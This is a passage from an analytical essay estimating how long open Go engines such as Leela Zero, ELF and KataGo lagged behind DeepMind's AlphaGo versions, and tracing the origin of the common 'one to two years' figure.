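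The effects of some choices also add up. At five seconds per move, KataGo's 20-block network of June 2020 on one V100 is 34 to 251 points ahead of the 40-block AlphaGo Zero with the higher reading, but 133 to 350 points behind with the lower one. With that last combination of choices, the lag for the strongest AlphaGo is longer than 32 months, and the matches up to June 2020 can't show when it ended. If proof requires a win against AlphaGo itself, none of the four lags has an end date.

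### Where "one to two years" comes from

The one-to-two-year figure seems to have no published derivation. The closest is a remark by Wu in the Jane Street blog post that announced the first KataGo paper in early 2019. He wrote that Leela Zero "has taken more than a year to reach top levels". He was explaining how much computation self-play training needs, and compared Leela Zero with AlphaZero, which trained for several days, and ELF, which used two thousand graphics processors.

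Wu's remark doesn't show that Leela Zero lagged AlphaGo by more than a year, because he didn't say that "top levels" meant the level of any AlphaGo version. The remark is easy to read that way because Leela Zero started in the month that the AlphaGo Zero paper appeared, so the length of its run is close to the time since publication. Wu also gave no upper limit.

Chess may also have contributed. DeepMind published the AlphaZero preprint in December 2017. Fourteen months later, in February 2019, Leela Chess Zero, an open project inspired by Leela Zero, won the TCEC Cup, a major computer chess competition, and played on a par with the best conventional engines, according to Tanksley and Wunsch. In chess, however, AlphaZero had played 1,000 games against Stockfish, an engine anyone can run, so outsiders could test their own engines against the same opponent. Tanksley and Wunsch note that Go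 had no comparable benchmark except top human players, who could no longer compete.

By 2019, some people were making the claim for Go as well. In RobertJasiek's thread, jann mentioned claims on Leela Zero's chat server that Leela Zero and MiniGo had reached AlphaGo Zero's level. He took the claims to be about the networks, regardless of hardware, and doubted them for Leela Zero. Another user noted that Leela Zero had played 16 million self-play games to AlphaGo Zero's 29 million, and guessed that Leela Zero was a bit weaker. Parity at that time would imply a lag of up to about two years from AlphaGo Zero's publication, but neither user calculated a lag.

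Several pairs of dates do produce a figure between one and two years:

- Master's online games to ELF's first network: 16 months
- the submission of the AlphaGo Zero paper to ELF's first network: 13 months
- the publication of that paper to ELF's final network: 16 months
- the publication of that paper to KataGo's network of June 2019: 20 months
- the publication of that paper to Leela Zero's estimated crossing of the 40-block version: 23 months

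Only some of these pairs compare programs of similar strength. ELF's first network was probably somewhat weaker than Master, so the 16-month lag from Master's online games is likely too short. The best-supported pair is publication to ELF's final network, because the two 20-block networks were the same size and trained similarly. The 20-month figure allows for the possibility that ELF fell slightly short, since KataGo was 69 points stronger.

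The lag behind AlphaGo Lee is 25 or 26 months counted from its match, or about six months counted from the publication of the AlphaGo Zero paper, and both figures fall outside the range of one to two years. The range is therefore slightly too low if it refers to the Lee Sedol match. For the 40-block AlphaGo Zero, only the earliest estimate falls within the range, and the cautious estimate exceeds it by eight months.

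### A target that stopped moving

All these lags measure the time open engines took to reach the strength of a program that DeepMind had stopped improving. According to *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), AlphaGo Zero passed AlphaGo Lee after 3 days of training and Master after 21, and DeepMind stopped the run after 40. The program gained roughly 327 points on DeepMind's scale in the last 19 days. Press coverage that pookpooi collected in October 2017 reported that the team didn't know the program's upper limit, and that it was already so strong that further training didn't seem worthwhile.

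Tian and colleagues note that AlphaZero, which DeepMind described two months later, needed only eight hours on 5,000 TPUs to reach the level of the three-day AlphaGo Zero. If DeepMind had continued, a longer run, a larger network or improvements like those Wu later made to the method would probably have produced a stronger program. Nobody outside the company knows how much stronger, so nobody outside it can date when an open engine would have caught up.

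Another approach is to measure the gap in strength on a fixed day. When Facebook released ELF's first network in May 2018, the open engines had just passed AlphaGo Lee, which was then more than two years old. That network was still about 370 to 450 points below the 40-block AlphaGo Zero with the higher reading, and 755 to 835 points below it with the lower one. DeepMind had published that version of AlphaGo Zero more than six months earlier and trained it before that.
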